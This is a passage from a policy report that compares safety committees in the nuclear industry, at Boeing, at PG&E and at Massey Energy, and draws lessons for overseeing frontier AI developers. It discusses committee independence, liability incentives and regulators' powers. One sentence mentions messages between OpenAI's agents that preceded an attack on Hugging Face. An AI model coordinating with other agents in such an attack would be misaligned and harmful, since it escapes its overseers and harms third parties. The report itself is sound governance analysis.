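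The Station Review Board worked on site and, according to NRC (1998), had at least six members, all managers at the plant or their direct reports. They came from operations, maintenance, planning, radiological controls, engineering and quality assurance. NRC specified that the board's function was to advise the plant manager, who also chose its chair. The board met at least once a month to review proposed changes, tests, reportable events and accidental releases of radioactivity. A second body, the Company Nuclear Review Board, received reports of violations and could ask the station board to investigate particular subjects.

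An on-site board knows the plant very well but has almost no independence, because its members review the work of their own departments and report to their own boss.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC also wanted engineers at each plant who worked only on safety. NRC's *Task I.B* describes the aim as a full-time, on-site staff that would review operating experience systematically. NRC's specifications for one two-reactor plant required an independent safety engineering group of at least five full-time engineers. The engineers studied NRC notices, industry warnings and incident reports, checked that staff were doing their work correctly, and made detailed recommendations for new procedures or equipment. They had no veto either, but they had far more time than the part-time members of a review board.

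The NRC also considered much broader requirements for plant management, including more staff and better training. Its advisers estimated that these could cut human errors by up to 20% at the worst-run plants and by 10% on average. They calculated that this would prevent about five core melts per million years of operation at one reactor. The estimated cost to industry and the NRC was about $66 million. The NRC gave the idea medium priority, then ended the work in 1987 and relied on the industry's own initiatives. Nobody had measured the benefits, and the estimates did not separate the effect of safety engineers from that of the other changes.

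The committees and engineering groups lost some of their legal protection in the 1990s. Because their duties were set out in the technical specifications, a plant needed a licence amendment before it could reorganise them, and many operators asked for more flexibility. The NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995) explained that they could move the requirements into their quality assurance plans. The NRC still had to approve any later change that reduced a commitment in the plan, but it was already reconsidering how large a reduction should need approval.

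An NRC project manager, Dorman (1996), then circulated a model evaluation for staff to adapt when they granted such requests. One of its reasons for granting them was that the rules on safety engineering groups were "not required to avert an immediate threat to the public health and safety". Hardly any review committee could meet that standard. Such committees are mainly useful for noticing problems that develop over months or years, so a plant can run safely without one at any given moment.

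### The Diablo Canyon committee

California has a more independent committee at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates electricity prices, created the committee in 1988 as part of a settlement over what customers would pay for the plant, according to the CPUC's *Resolution E-5460* (2026).

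The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee has three members. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's Energy Commission each appoint one, for staggered three-year terms. They choose from a shortlist that the utilities commission's president draws up after inviting public comment, and PG&E has no vote at any stage.

To prevent conflicts of interest, PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) bars from the committee anyone who received $500 or more from PG&E in the previous year or has $2,000 or more invested in it. It also excludes anyone who has supported or opposed PG&E as a witness or party in official proceedings about the plant, which keeps out the company's allies and some of its best-informed critics.

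PG&E also pays outside experts to sit on a committee of its own, the Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee. The two looked quite different in 2023:

| | Independent Safety Committee | PG&E's own committee |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | A retired NRC judge, an industry consultant and a professor of nuclear engineering | Four retired nuclear industry executives and a retired regulator |
| Who chooses them | Three state officials | PG&E |
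| Usual schedule | Three public meetings a year, each lasting a day and a half | At least two site visits a year, typically four days each |
| Pay | $270 an hour, plus $10,800 a year | $250 to $300 an hour |

The state committee can obtain operating reports every quarter, inspect the site and hire its own experts. Its meetings are open to the public, and it must record and broadcast them. Electricity customers ultimately pay for the committee. The charter capped its budget at $673,077 for 1996, with the cap rising 1.5% a year to about $1 million in 2023. The cost of work on whether to keep the plant open longer came on top of that.

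The members have no authority over the plant or its staff. They send their annual report to PG&E first, and the company must respond in writing within 45 days. The response becomes part of the report, which then goes to state officials. The governor, the attorney general, the utilities commission and the Energy Commission may each ask the NRC to make PG&E adopt a recommendation, and PG&E may oppose the request. The state could have given the members little more power, because federal law leaves reactor safety to the NRC.

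In 2022 California lawmakers made it possible for the plant to run longer than planned and wrote the committee into state law. *Public Utilities Code section 712.1* requires the committee to continue until the plant has closed and all its spent fuel is in dry storage. The operator must respond to the committee's findings every year, and the NRC receives both the findings and the response. The committee began as part of a settlement, but it now has a firmer legal basis than the one the NRC left for the safety engineering groups.

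The committee's effect on safety is difficult to measure. In a presentation on the NRC's oversight of the plant, Hayes reported that all of the plant's performance indicators for 2025 were green and that inspectors' six findings were of very low significance. A well-run plant with a full-time federal regulator might have had the same results without a state committee.

Public meetings bring safety problems into the open. Mothers for Peace, a local group that opposes the plant, says that its earthquake expert testified to the committee in June 2025, and that PG&E admitted at the hearing that it had not evaluated whether an earthquake on a fault directly beneath the plant could destroy it. A private committee would be much less likely to produce such an admission. The committee could publicise the gap and recommend a study, but it had no power to shut the plant down pending that study. The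 NRC rejected the group's own petition to close the plant.

### What Davis-Besse's boards did not prevent

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid on the vessel that holds the fuel, when the nozzle tipped sideways. They then found a hole beside it with an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six and a half inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the coolant in.

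The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published that September, concluded that the event was preventable. Leaks of this type had corroded components at other plants for more than 30 years. Boric acid deposits were visible on the Davis-Besse head during a refuelling shutdown in April 2000. In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at another plant, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until its next refuelling. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant down, then accepted the company's case for running it until 16 February.

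The plant's 1998 specifications required the Station Review Board to review reports of abnormal degradation in systems designed to contain radioactive material, which included this corrosion. Despite this board and a company-level board above it, the corrosion continued until a repair exposed it by chance.

Part of the explanation may be that a duty to review reports is useful only if somebody writes them. The industry and the NRC expected leaking coolant to leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel, so they considered the deposits worth attention but not a significant danger. Managers who shared that belief would have had little reason to report the deposits as abnormal degradation, or to question colleagues who didn't.

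Outside members, even respected nuclear engineers, might well have made the same mistake, because independence from management protects against commercial pressure but not against a mistaken belief that most of a profession holds. Tests had shown that wet boric acid could eat away steel at up to four inches a year, but few NRC staff appreciated the result. The task force criticised the NRC for accepting the industry's assumptions about the cracks without checking several of the most important ones.

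The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004. The following year the NRC proposed a penalty of about $5.45 million, according to an agency notice. The NRC also reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations. The agency says it was not satisfied until 2009 that the operator had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident.

Other evidence about internal review is thin and not very encouraging. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, monitored problems at a selection of US plants and found that internal auditors had identified none of them. It attributed 35% of the problems to workers' mistakes and 44% to poor procedures, which auditors should be well placed to notice. However, auditors are not review committees, and no study seems to compare the safety records of plants with strong and weak committees.

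### What would carry over to AI

The reject and report rule would be easy to write into an AI law. A developer whose safety committee advised against a release would have to tell a public authority before going ahead, and explain its decision. Like ONR, the law could count only serious recommendations as advice, perhaps by limiting the duty to risks of severe harm that state laws already define.

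Several British rules would fix weaknesses in OpenAI's arrangement. A British licensee needs ONR's approval to change its committee's terms, whereas OpenAI's Foundation only has to notify California's attorney general. If OpenAI also had to send its committee's minutes to a regulator within 14 days, as British licensees must, officials could see how the committee used its powers without revealing a model's weaknesses to attackers.

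Britain also has a workable way to decide which changes should go to the committee. The licensee drafts a schedule of matters to refer, the committee comments on it, and ONR can add to it. For an AI developer, the schedule could include large training runs, the start of internal use and the restart of a test after an incident. Management would still choose most of what the committee reviews, but it could not make all of those choices alone.

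The safety engineering groups may be an even better model for catching early signs of trouble, such as the messages between OpenAI's agents two months before the Hugging Face attack. Five engineers who had no product to ship, and whose job was to read incident reports from across the company and from rivals, might have connected those messages with the suspicious activity in June. They might also have missed the connection, as the experts at Davis-Besse did, but a board committee that meets only occasionally would be much less likely to make it.

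Three features of nuclear power would be harder to reproduce, starting with the regulator. A British nuclear plant manager has to take the committee's advice seriously because the Office for Nuclear Regulation can act on it. No American authority has comparable power over frontier models, so a notice sent to a state attorney general might lead only to a lawsuit after the release. The rule would probably work best at first in the EU, where the European Commission can have a model recalled.

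Nuclear engineers also have common standards, which AI safety lacks. A committee member who worries that one fault could disable every pump is raising a problem that engineers have studied for decades.

The last difference is that AI companies move faster. British licensees schedule committee papers well in advance, and major changes to a plant take months or years. AI companies release models every few weeks, so a notice sent "as soon as practicable" could reach the regulator an hour before launch. The rule would need a waiting period to be of much use, and that would give an advisory committee the power to delay a release briefly.

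Even a strong regulator can become weaker. Mothers for Peace and Friends of the Earth (2025) shared a concern raised by Robert Budnitz, a long-serving member of the Diablo Canyon committee who once ran the NRC's research office, that new federal measures could reduce the NRC's long-term ability to oversee the plant. If that happened, the committee would still hold its public meetings and PG&E would still have to answer its reports, but the NRC would be less able to act on requests to enforce the committee's recommendations.

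## Committees imposed after disasters: Boeing, PG&E and Massey Energy

Unlike nuclear safety committees, which were a condition of a plant's licence, the board safety committees at Boeing, the utility PG&E and the coal company Massey Energy were formed after fatal accidents, under pressure from shareholders, lawmakers or courts. Each company then had another serious accident with its committee in place. Regulators, prosecutors and judges were also pressing all three companies at the time, so the committees' effect is hard to isolate.

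### The duty to watch for danger

Boeing, like OpenAI and Anthropic, is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have shaped much of the law on what directors must do about safety. That law starts with a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The judge said that directors must try in good faith to find out whether their company is obeying the law.

Shareholders can show a breach of this duty by proving that the directors either set up no system for bringing such problems to the board, or had one and consciously ignored what they learned from it. The directors must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The Caremark judge called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on, as quoted in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011). Shareholders normally bring the claim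 as a derivative action, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people it injured.

Few of these claims survived a motion to dismiss until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The directors argued that the company was subject to food safety rules and inspections. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them from having their own system for monitoring food safety, because it was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

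Two years later shareholders used the same argument against Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that none of the board's committees was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that staff complaints had no route to the directors. They also alleged that in February 2019, between the two crashes, the board decided to put off its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against the directors on 7 September 2021, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. At that stage Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' account was true.

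These rulings give directors a strong reason to have a safety committee, but a weaker reason to make it effective. Once a committee meets regularly and keeps minutes, shareholders can hardly argue that the board had no system, so they must prove instead that directors consciously ignored a danger. The duty is also strongest where a company is breaking the law. Aircraft makers and food companies must follow detailed safety rules, while AI developers have few to follow. A developer's directors would be most exposed to liability if they knew that managers kept violating the company's own safety framework, since three states now penalise such violations.

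### What Boeing's shareholders obtained

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million two months after the ruling, so no court decided whether they had acted in bad faith. The settlement was one of the largest ever in a derivative action. ISS, a firm that advises large investors, noted that the directors were fully insured and that their insurers paid Boeing the whole sum. Directors at other companies may therefore worry less about having to pay personally than one would expect from the size of the settlement.

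The settlement also changed how Boeing governs itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*, the company agreed to:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and have at least three such directors
- require in its bylaws that the chair of the board be independent
- hire an ombudsman to help employees who report safety problems and fear retaliation.

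The ombudsman programme has to last only five years. The ombudsman is meant to be a neutral third party but reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, a company manager.

Boeing's directors created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee before Zurn's ruling, though a lawsuit was already likely. According to Boeing (2019), the board formed a temporary committee the month after the second crash to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. After five months, the board recommended a new safety organisation that would report to senior leaders and to the permanent committee.

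### The Aerospace Safety Committee and the door plug

Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) gives the committee a remit that covers design, development, certification, production, maintenance and operation, as well as Boeing's dealings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Members can hire outside experts at the company's expense. They can meet the chief engineer, the head of quality and the ombudsman without the chief executive present, and they advise on the safety part of executives' performance reviews. At every meeting, they must hear about significant safety events since the previous meeting.

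The committee can only review these matters and make recommendations to the board. The charter doesn't let it stop a production line or hold back an aircraft. The board elects the committee's members every year and can remove any of them at any time.

All members must be independent directors, and "to the extent possible" they should have relevant expertise. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) had almost the same membership rule. The five members listed in Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for its 2026 shareholder meeting look well qualified. They include a retired airline pilot who was also inspector general of the US Air Force, a former head of GE's aircraft engine business and an admiral who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Bradley Tilden, who joined in December 2025, used to run Alaska Airlines. The committee met 16 times in 2025, more than any other board committee.

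An accident on an Alaska Airlines flight had shown the committee's limits nearly two years before Tilden joined. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and closed it again without its four bolts, and nobody had documented the removal, although this was required. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

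Boeing's board committee could have asked whether workers reliably recorded the parts they removed, even though no board committee could have spotted the four missing bolts. Unreliable recording was a lasting weakness in production and fell within the committee's remit. It is not publicly known whether members ever asked about it.

An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported seven weeks later. It had interviewed more than 250 people, and it made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had the right policies on paper, but many employees did not understand them, and some doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation.

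That finding matters for any committee that gets most of its information from senior managers, who may sincerely believe that the policies are working. Boeing's committee now also reviews submissions to the company's "Speak Up" reporting system at least twice a year, but in 2025 the audit committee reviewed investigations into whistleblowers' allegations. If the two committees do not share what they learn, each may see only part of a pattern.

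### The FAA's production limit

After the door plug failure, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month and gave it 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality problems. The Aerospace Safety Committee oversaw later work on the plan, but the FAA had set the deadline and controlled the production limit Boeing most wanted lifted.

The FAA has eased its restrictions on Boeing in stages. It let Boeing build 42 aircraft a month from October 2025, then approved 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). In July, after an eight-month review of the company's production and quality systems, it again let Boeing certify that its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft were fit to fly (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft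 from a new 737 line or increase production again. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) describes the preparations.

The criminal courts were less effective. In 2021, Boeing avoided a trial for deceiving the FAA about the MAX by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion and improve its compliance. The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea with an outside monitor, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected it. In May 2025, Boeing and the department replaced the plea deal with an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing hires a compliance consultant and has no court-supervised monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, though he doubted that this served the public interest.

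### PG&E before the statute

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people. The CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, fined the company $1.6 billion. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. A judge put the company on probation for five years from January 2017, with a monitor to check its work.

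By then PG&E's board had a committee for nuclear power, operations and safety, separate from the two committees that watch over the Diablo Canyon plant. The CPUC also hired the consultancy NorthStar to study the company's safety culture. NorthStar delivered its assessment in May 2017, but the CPUC did not order PG&E to carry out the recommendations until 29 November 2018, according to the CPUC's *Safety Culture and Governance*.

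Three weeks before that order, a worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims it estimated at $30 billion or more. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E brought in a new chief executive and ten new directors that April. In response, the CPUC proposed requiring the company to submit details of the directors' "safety experience and qualifications", according to the trade publication Utility Dive. NorthStar had just recommended adding safety qualifications for the board. PG&E therefore had a safety committee for years before it settled who was qualified to serve on it.

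### California's reward for having a committee

Lawmakers took up the question that summer in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), known as AB 1054. California can hold a utility liable for a fire its equipment starts even if the utility was not negligent, and investors feared that one more large fire would ruin another company. The bill set up a Wildfire Fund to pay such claims. Utilities and their customers jointly pay for the fund, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis for legislators, *AB 1054* (2019).

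A utility gets the most from the fund if it holds a safety certificate. Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*, from the state office that now issues the certificates, lists seven conditions. One is a safety committee of the board "composed of members with relevant safety experience". The others include an approved wildfire prevention plan, an approved executive pay structure, regular safety reports to the state and agreement to act on the latest assessment of the company's safety culture. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting a Safety Culture Assessment Framework for the Large Investor-Owned Utilities* later set out how to assess safety culture at all the large utilities.

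The certificate helps a utility in two ways after a fire. Under the 2019 law, the CPUC presumes that a certified utility acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt. If the CPUC still finds that some of the costs were unreasonable, the utility has to repay the fund, but only up to a limit based on the value of its power lines.

Suppose a fire costs the fund $8 billion, the CPUC rules that $5 billion of this was the utility's fault, and the utility's limit is $3 billion. The utility repays $3 billion if it has a certificate and the full $5 billion if it doesn't. *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman, explains that the limit doesn't apply without a certificate. The limit also doesn't apply if the utility consciously disregarded other people's safety.

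This part of the law does not require utilities to have a committee, but they need one to get the certificate, and giving up the certificate would be reckless. The reward worked very well as a way to get utilities to form committees, since PG&E and the state's other two large private electricity companies have all obtained the certificate.

The certificate condition is much less convincing as a way to bring about good committees. Under *Public Utilities Code section 8389*, as published by Public.Law, the state office "shall issue" the certificate to a company that documents the conditions. For the committee condition, the company must show that the committee exists and that its members have relevant experience. The condition does not require the members to be independent, protect them from removal or give them any power. Southern California Edison received its certificate in December 2024,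 a few weeks before the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles. Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire.

A state could offer AI developers something similar by limiting the damages they owe if they have a qualifying safety committee. This would be a fifth way to impose the duty, alongside stock listing, licences, size thresholds and government contracts. It would reach private companies and probably meet less resistance than a direct order. But a limit on damages is worth little to a company that does not expect to pay them, and the law on who pays for harm done with an AI model is far less settled than California's law on wildfires. A limit could also make developers less careful, because they would bear less of the cost of a disaster.

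The state could reduce that danger by tying the reward to the committee's decisions. A developer that released a model against its committee's advice would lose the limit on its liability for any harm the model caused. The committee would have considerable influence even without a veto, and insurers and lenders would want to know how it had voted.

### PG&E's record since 2019

PG&E's equipment kept starting deadly fires. The Zogg Fire killed four people in September 2020, and the Dixie Fire burned almost a million acres the following year. When the company's probation ended in January 2022, Judge William Alsup, who had supervised it, wrote that he had to "acknowledge failure". He counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during the five years of probation. Many of those deaths came before AB 1054, so they are weak evidence about the committee that law required and better evidence of the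 limits of probation, under which a judge and a full-time monitor oversaw PG&E.

When the CPUC approved PG&E's exit from bankruptcy in 2020, it made its own oversight stricter by adopting a six-step enforcement process that could end with the company losing its licence. It began the first step in April 2021, after finding that less than 5% of PG&E's extra tree-clearing in 2020 had been on its 20 most dangerous power lines. PG&E had to write a plan to correct this and report on it every 90 days. The CPUC ended this step in late 2022.

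A board safety committee should catch this sort of failure. Members did not need expertise in forestry or electrical engineering to ask whether crews were starting with the most dangerous lines. Either they did not ask, or the answer did not change the order of the work.

In 2022 the CPUC also appointed the consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners as an independent safety monitor for five years. Its staff inspect PG&E's work in the field and publish reports twice a year, which gives the state information that doesn't depend on the board.

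The company's results have improved. In 2021 PG&E began adjusting its lines so that the power cuts out within a tenth of a second when something touches them. It reported 68% fewer fires on lines with these settings in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020. The settings also caused more than 2,000 unexpected power cuts that year. Weather affects fires too, and the 68% figure comes from PG&E itself, but a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. There seems to be no public evidence that the safety committee proposed the change or overcame resistance to it.

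### Massey Energy's quarterly reports

Massey was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States. A senior colleague called the management style of its chief executive, Don Blankenship, "autocratic". In 2005 Blankenship told mine superintendents to ignore any instruction to do anything other than "run coal", such as building structures that help ventilate a mine. He wrote again days later to say he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety.

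Shareholders had already tried once to reform Massey, suing in 2002 over insider trading and environmental violations, among other things. Mining Monthly's *Massey lawsuit settled* reported that Massey agreed to enlarge its board from nine to twelve members, lower the retirement age for directors and recommend making its bylaws easier to change. Massey Energy's *Stipulation of Settlement* (2005) named Blankenship among the defendants.

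A second derivative action followed in 2007, after two miners died in a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine. A West Virginia judge approved a settlement in June 2008. According to Strine, it required Massey to form a Safety and Environmental Committee of the board, which would report every quarter on whether the company was obeying mine safety law. Motley Rice (2008), the plaintiffs' law firm, did not mention the committee when it announced the settlement. It emphasized two new vice presidents, one for safety and one for the environment, and a yearly report to shareholders.

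Massey complied, and its directors could cite other efforts, such as a programme to find and remove hazards. Yet the number of safety citations from federal inspectors rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when it reached 10,653. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An investigation for the state's governor found that the company had failed to ventilate the mine properly, control coal dust and maintain the water sprays that put out small fires. Miners had warned managers about the ventilation, but the managers told them not to worry.

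The directors argued that citations had increased because inspectors had become stricter, and they preferred to measure violations per day of inspection. On that measure Massey was slightly worse than the industry average in 2008, at 1.03, and slightly better in 2009, at 0.92. The measure is reasonable for comparing companies, but it averages safe and dangerous mines together. In 2009 inspectors ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times for serious and repeated violations, at nearly 19 times the national rate. A safety committee at an AI developer could make the same mistake if it looked only at averages across the company's models.

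Those 48 orders also show that the power to stop work is not always enough. Inspectors used it repeatedly at this mine, but each order dealt with a particular hazard and left the same managers in charge. Massey's board could have replaced them, but it kept Blankenship as chief executive. The lead independent director, retired admiral Bobby Inman, had no management job to protect, yet he shared Blankenship's view that the inspectors were biased against non-union mines.

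Strine, who later wrote the *Marchand* opinion, thought it plausible that the independent directors had only gone "through the motions". He expected the shareholders' claims to survive a motion to dismiss, but would not block Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. In the 2017 ruling *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the shareholders could no longer sue on Massey's behalf because they had exchanged their shares in the sale, and it dismissed their claims. The directors never had to explain at trial what their committee had done with its quarterly reports.

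The government had more success. In December 2011, Alpha agreed to a $209 million settlement, including $80 million for safety improvements and $48 million for research, according to Robbins Geller, another law firm that represented shareholders. Blankenship went to prison for a year for conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

### The three committees compared

The four questions from the start show how alike these committees were on paper.

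| | Boeing | PG&E | Massey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members? | The board, at any time | The board, though the state requires relevant experience | The board |
| What can it stop? | Nothing; it recommends | Nothing under the statute | Nothing under the settlement terms made public |
| What does it learn? | Safety events at every meeting, staff reports twice a year | Much of it from managers, with public reports from a state monitor since 2022 | Compliance with safety law, reported quarterly |
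| Who enforces its decisions? | The board | The board; the state can withhold a certificate if there is no committee | The board; a court could enforce only the settlement |

Of the three committees, Boeing's has the best access to information and probably the most expertise. All three depended on their boards to act, so they could do little if the board sided with the chief executive. OpenAI's committee is considerably stronger than all three because it can halt a release that management has approved.

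Most of the improvements that outsiders can trace had causes other than the committees. Boeing built fewer aircraft because the FAA limited production, and it had to satisfy the FAA before each increase. PG&E focused on its most dangerous lines after the CPUC stepped in. Massey's buyer paid the $80 million for safer mines under a settlement with the government. In each case, a public body could withhold something the company needed or make it pay money.

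The committees may have helped in less visible ways. Boeing's members could have pressed managers to take the FAA's plan seriously, and their advice on executives' pay may have made managers more careful. PG&E's directors may have supported the faster power cuts when customers complained. A company that has to satisfy a regulator also needs a board member who understands what the regulator wants.

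We cannot tell from these cases how much difference the committees made. Boeing and PG&E changed their leaders, safety systems and committees within a few years, while regulators were watching closely, and Massey ceased to exist as a separate company about a year after the explosion. All three cases are also well known because something went wrong, whereas a committee that quietly persuaded a company to fix a pipeline or ground an aircraft would attract no lawsuit and little research.

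Boeing's summary of its committee's work in 2025 lists the subjects members reviewed and oversaw but gives no example of a decision they changed. If the law required a safety committee to record each recommendation and what management did about it, a regulator could at least check whether the committee had influenced decisions.

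## Who counts as independent

Massey's lead independent director shared the chief executive's distrust of mine inspectors, although he had no job at the company to protect. A statute that requires independent committee members needs to define independence carefully, and it could borrow one of three tests from American law: the SEC's rule for audit committees, the stock exchanges' lists of disqualifying ties, or the case-by-case inquiry that Delaware judges make when shareholders sue.

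Regulators, exchanges and judges developed these tests mainly to protect shareholders from managers. A safety committee may have to protect the public from both managers and shareholders, and that changes which ties matter.

### Fees and business dealings

Under the SEC's Rule 10A-3, an audit committee member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. The rule sets no minimum, so a $500 consulting fee disqualifies a member. The ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy where the member is a partner or executive.

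Members also cannot be affiliates of the company. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. Someone who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares does not count as controlling the company. Owning more than 10% does not automatically disqualify a member.

The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, has a longer list of "bright lines", which are fixed limits that leave no room for judgment. A director is not independent if:

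- the director worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative was an executive there
- the director or a close relative received more than $120,000 directly from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, not counting board fees and pensions
- the director works for another business, or a close relative is an executive there, and its dealings with the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years.

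Other tests cover ties to the company's auditor and cases where executives sit on each other's pay committees. Even a director who passes all of these tests is independent only if the board, made up of the director's own colleagues, also decides that the director has no "material relationship" with the company.

The 2% limit rises with the size of the other business. A developer could pay a cloud computing company with $200 billion in revenue up to $4 billion a year, and an employee of the cloud company could still pass the NYSE's test. The SEC's fee ban would not disqualify this person either, because it covers indirect payments only when they go to firms that sell professional services such as law, accounting and consulting.

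### Friends, colleagues and donors

Delaware judges can consider more than financial ties when deciding whether someone is independent. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, shareholders had sued several directors, and the board asked a committee of two Stanford professors to decide how to handle the lawsuit. One defendant was another Stanford professor, who had taught a member of the committee. A second had steered millions of dollars in donations to the university. The third, Oracle's chief executive, had also given millions and was considering giving more.

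Judge Leo Strine, who later wrote the Massey opinion, doubted that the professors could be impartial and refused to dismiss the lawsuit. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) noted that the NYSE's bright-line rules did not specifically forbid any of these ties.

A judge examines a member's ties only after somebody sues, which is too late for a committee that must vote on a model next week. Tung doubted that any rule written in advance could list every tie that matters, and thought the law might have to rely on judges. A regulator could review each candidate's ties before appointment. Britain's nuclear regulator can already object to a licensee's choice of committee member.

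Even weak social ties seem to matter. Tung described Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim's study of the boards of America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005. Hwang and Kim recorded whether each director shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry with the chief executive, and treated directors with two or more of these links as socially dependent.

Hwang and Kim found that boards meeting only the conventional test of independence paid their chief executives about as much as other boards did. Where most directors were free of both financial and social ties, total pay was $3.3 million lower on average, against a mean of $12.8 million. When one member of an otherwise independent audit committee had social ties to the chief executive, the chief executive's bonus was about $734,000 higher. Hwang and Kim could not rule out every other explanation,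 and Tung pointed out that they had not controlled for some social influences already known to raise pay.

In AI, this test would disqualify a large share of experts. A computer scientist who has worked in the industry already has two links to any chief executive with the same background, even if they are not friends.

### The ties that matter in AI

| Tie | SEC rule | NYSE bright lines | How it could sway a vote |
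|---|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer | Allowed, short of control | Allowed | A delay may cut their value |
| Job at a compute supplier | Usually allowed | Limited by size of payments | The supplier profits when the developer grows |
| Job at a customer | Usually allowed | Limited by size of payments | The customer wants new models early |
| Gift to the member's university | Usually allowed | Does not count as a payment | The university may want another |
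| Hope of a job at the developer | No rule | No rule | A refusal may annoy a future employer |
| Investment in a rival | No rule | No rule | A delay helps the rival |
| Friendship with managers | No rule | No rule | Members may trust weak assurances |

The most serious gap concerns share ownership. Under NYSE rules, even a large shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because the test is independence from management. This makes sense for accounts, since a shareholder loses money if managers falsify them. But owning shares can discourage a safety committee member from delaying a release. If a three-month delay cut the share price by 5%, a member holding $10 million of shares would lose $500,000 by voting for the delay. Companies often pay directors partly in shares, and Rule 10A-3 allows this as ordinary board pay. An AI statute should require the developer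 to pay safety committee members in cash and forbid them to hold its shares or options.

A committee member who has invested in a rival has the opposite bias, because the member profits when the developer's model is late. To outsiders, that member's vote to delay a release would look like admirable caution. Developers could fairly complain if a statute ignored this conflict of interest.

Business ties are common on AI boards. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the OpenAI nonprofit's ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

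### Facebook's privacy committee

A member with no ties can still depend on management if managers choose the members or can remove them. US regulators addressed both problems in a settlement with Facebook, now Meta. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of breaking an earlier order about users' privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and change how its board oversees privacy. Two commissioners dissented, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) took effect after a judge approved the settlement.

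Facebook had 120 days to create a privacy committee and a nominating committee on its board, both made up of independent directors. The privacy committee had to meet at least four times a year. The board could appoint or remove privacy committee members only if the nominating committee recommended it first. The board also needed the nominating committee's recommendation before it could propose new directors.

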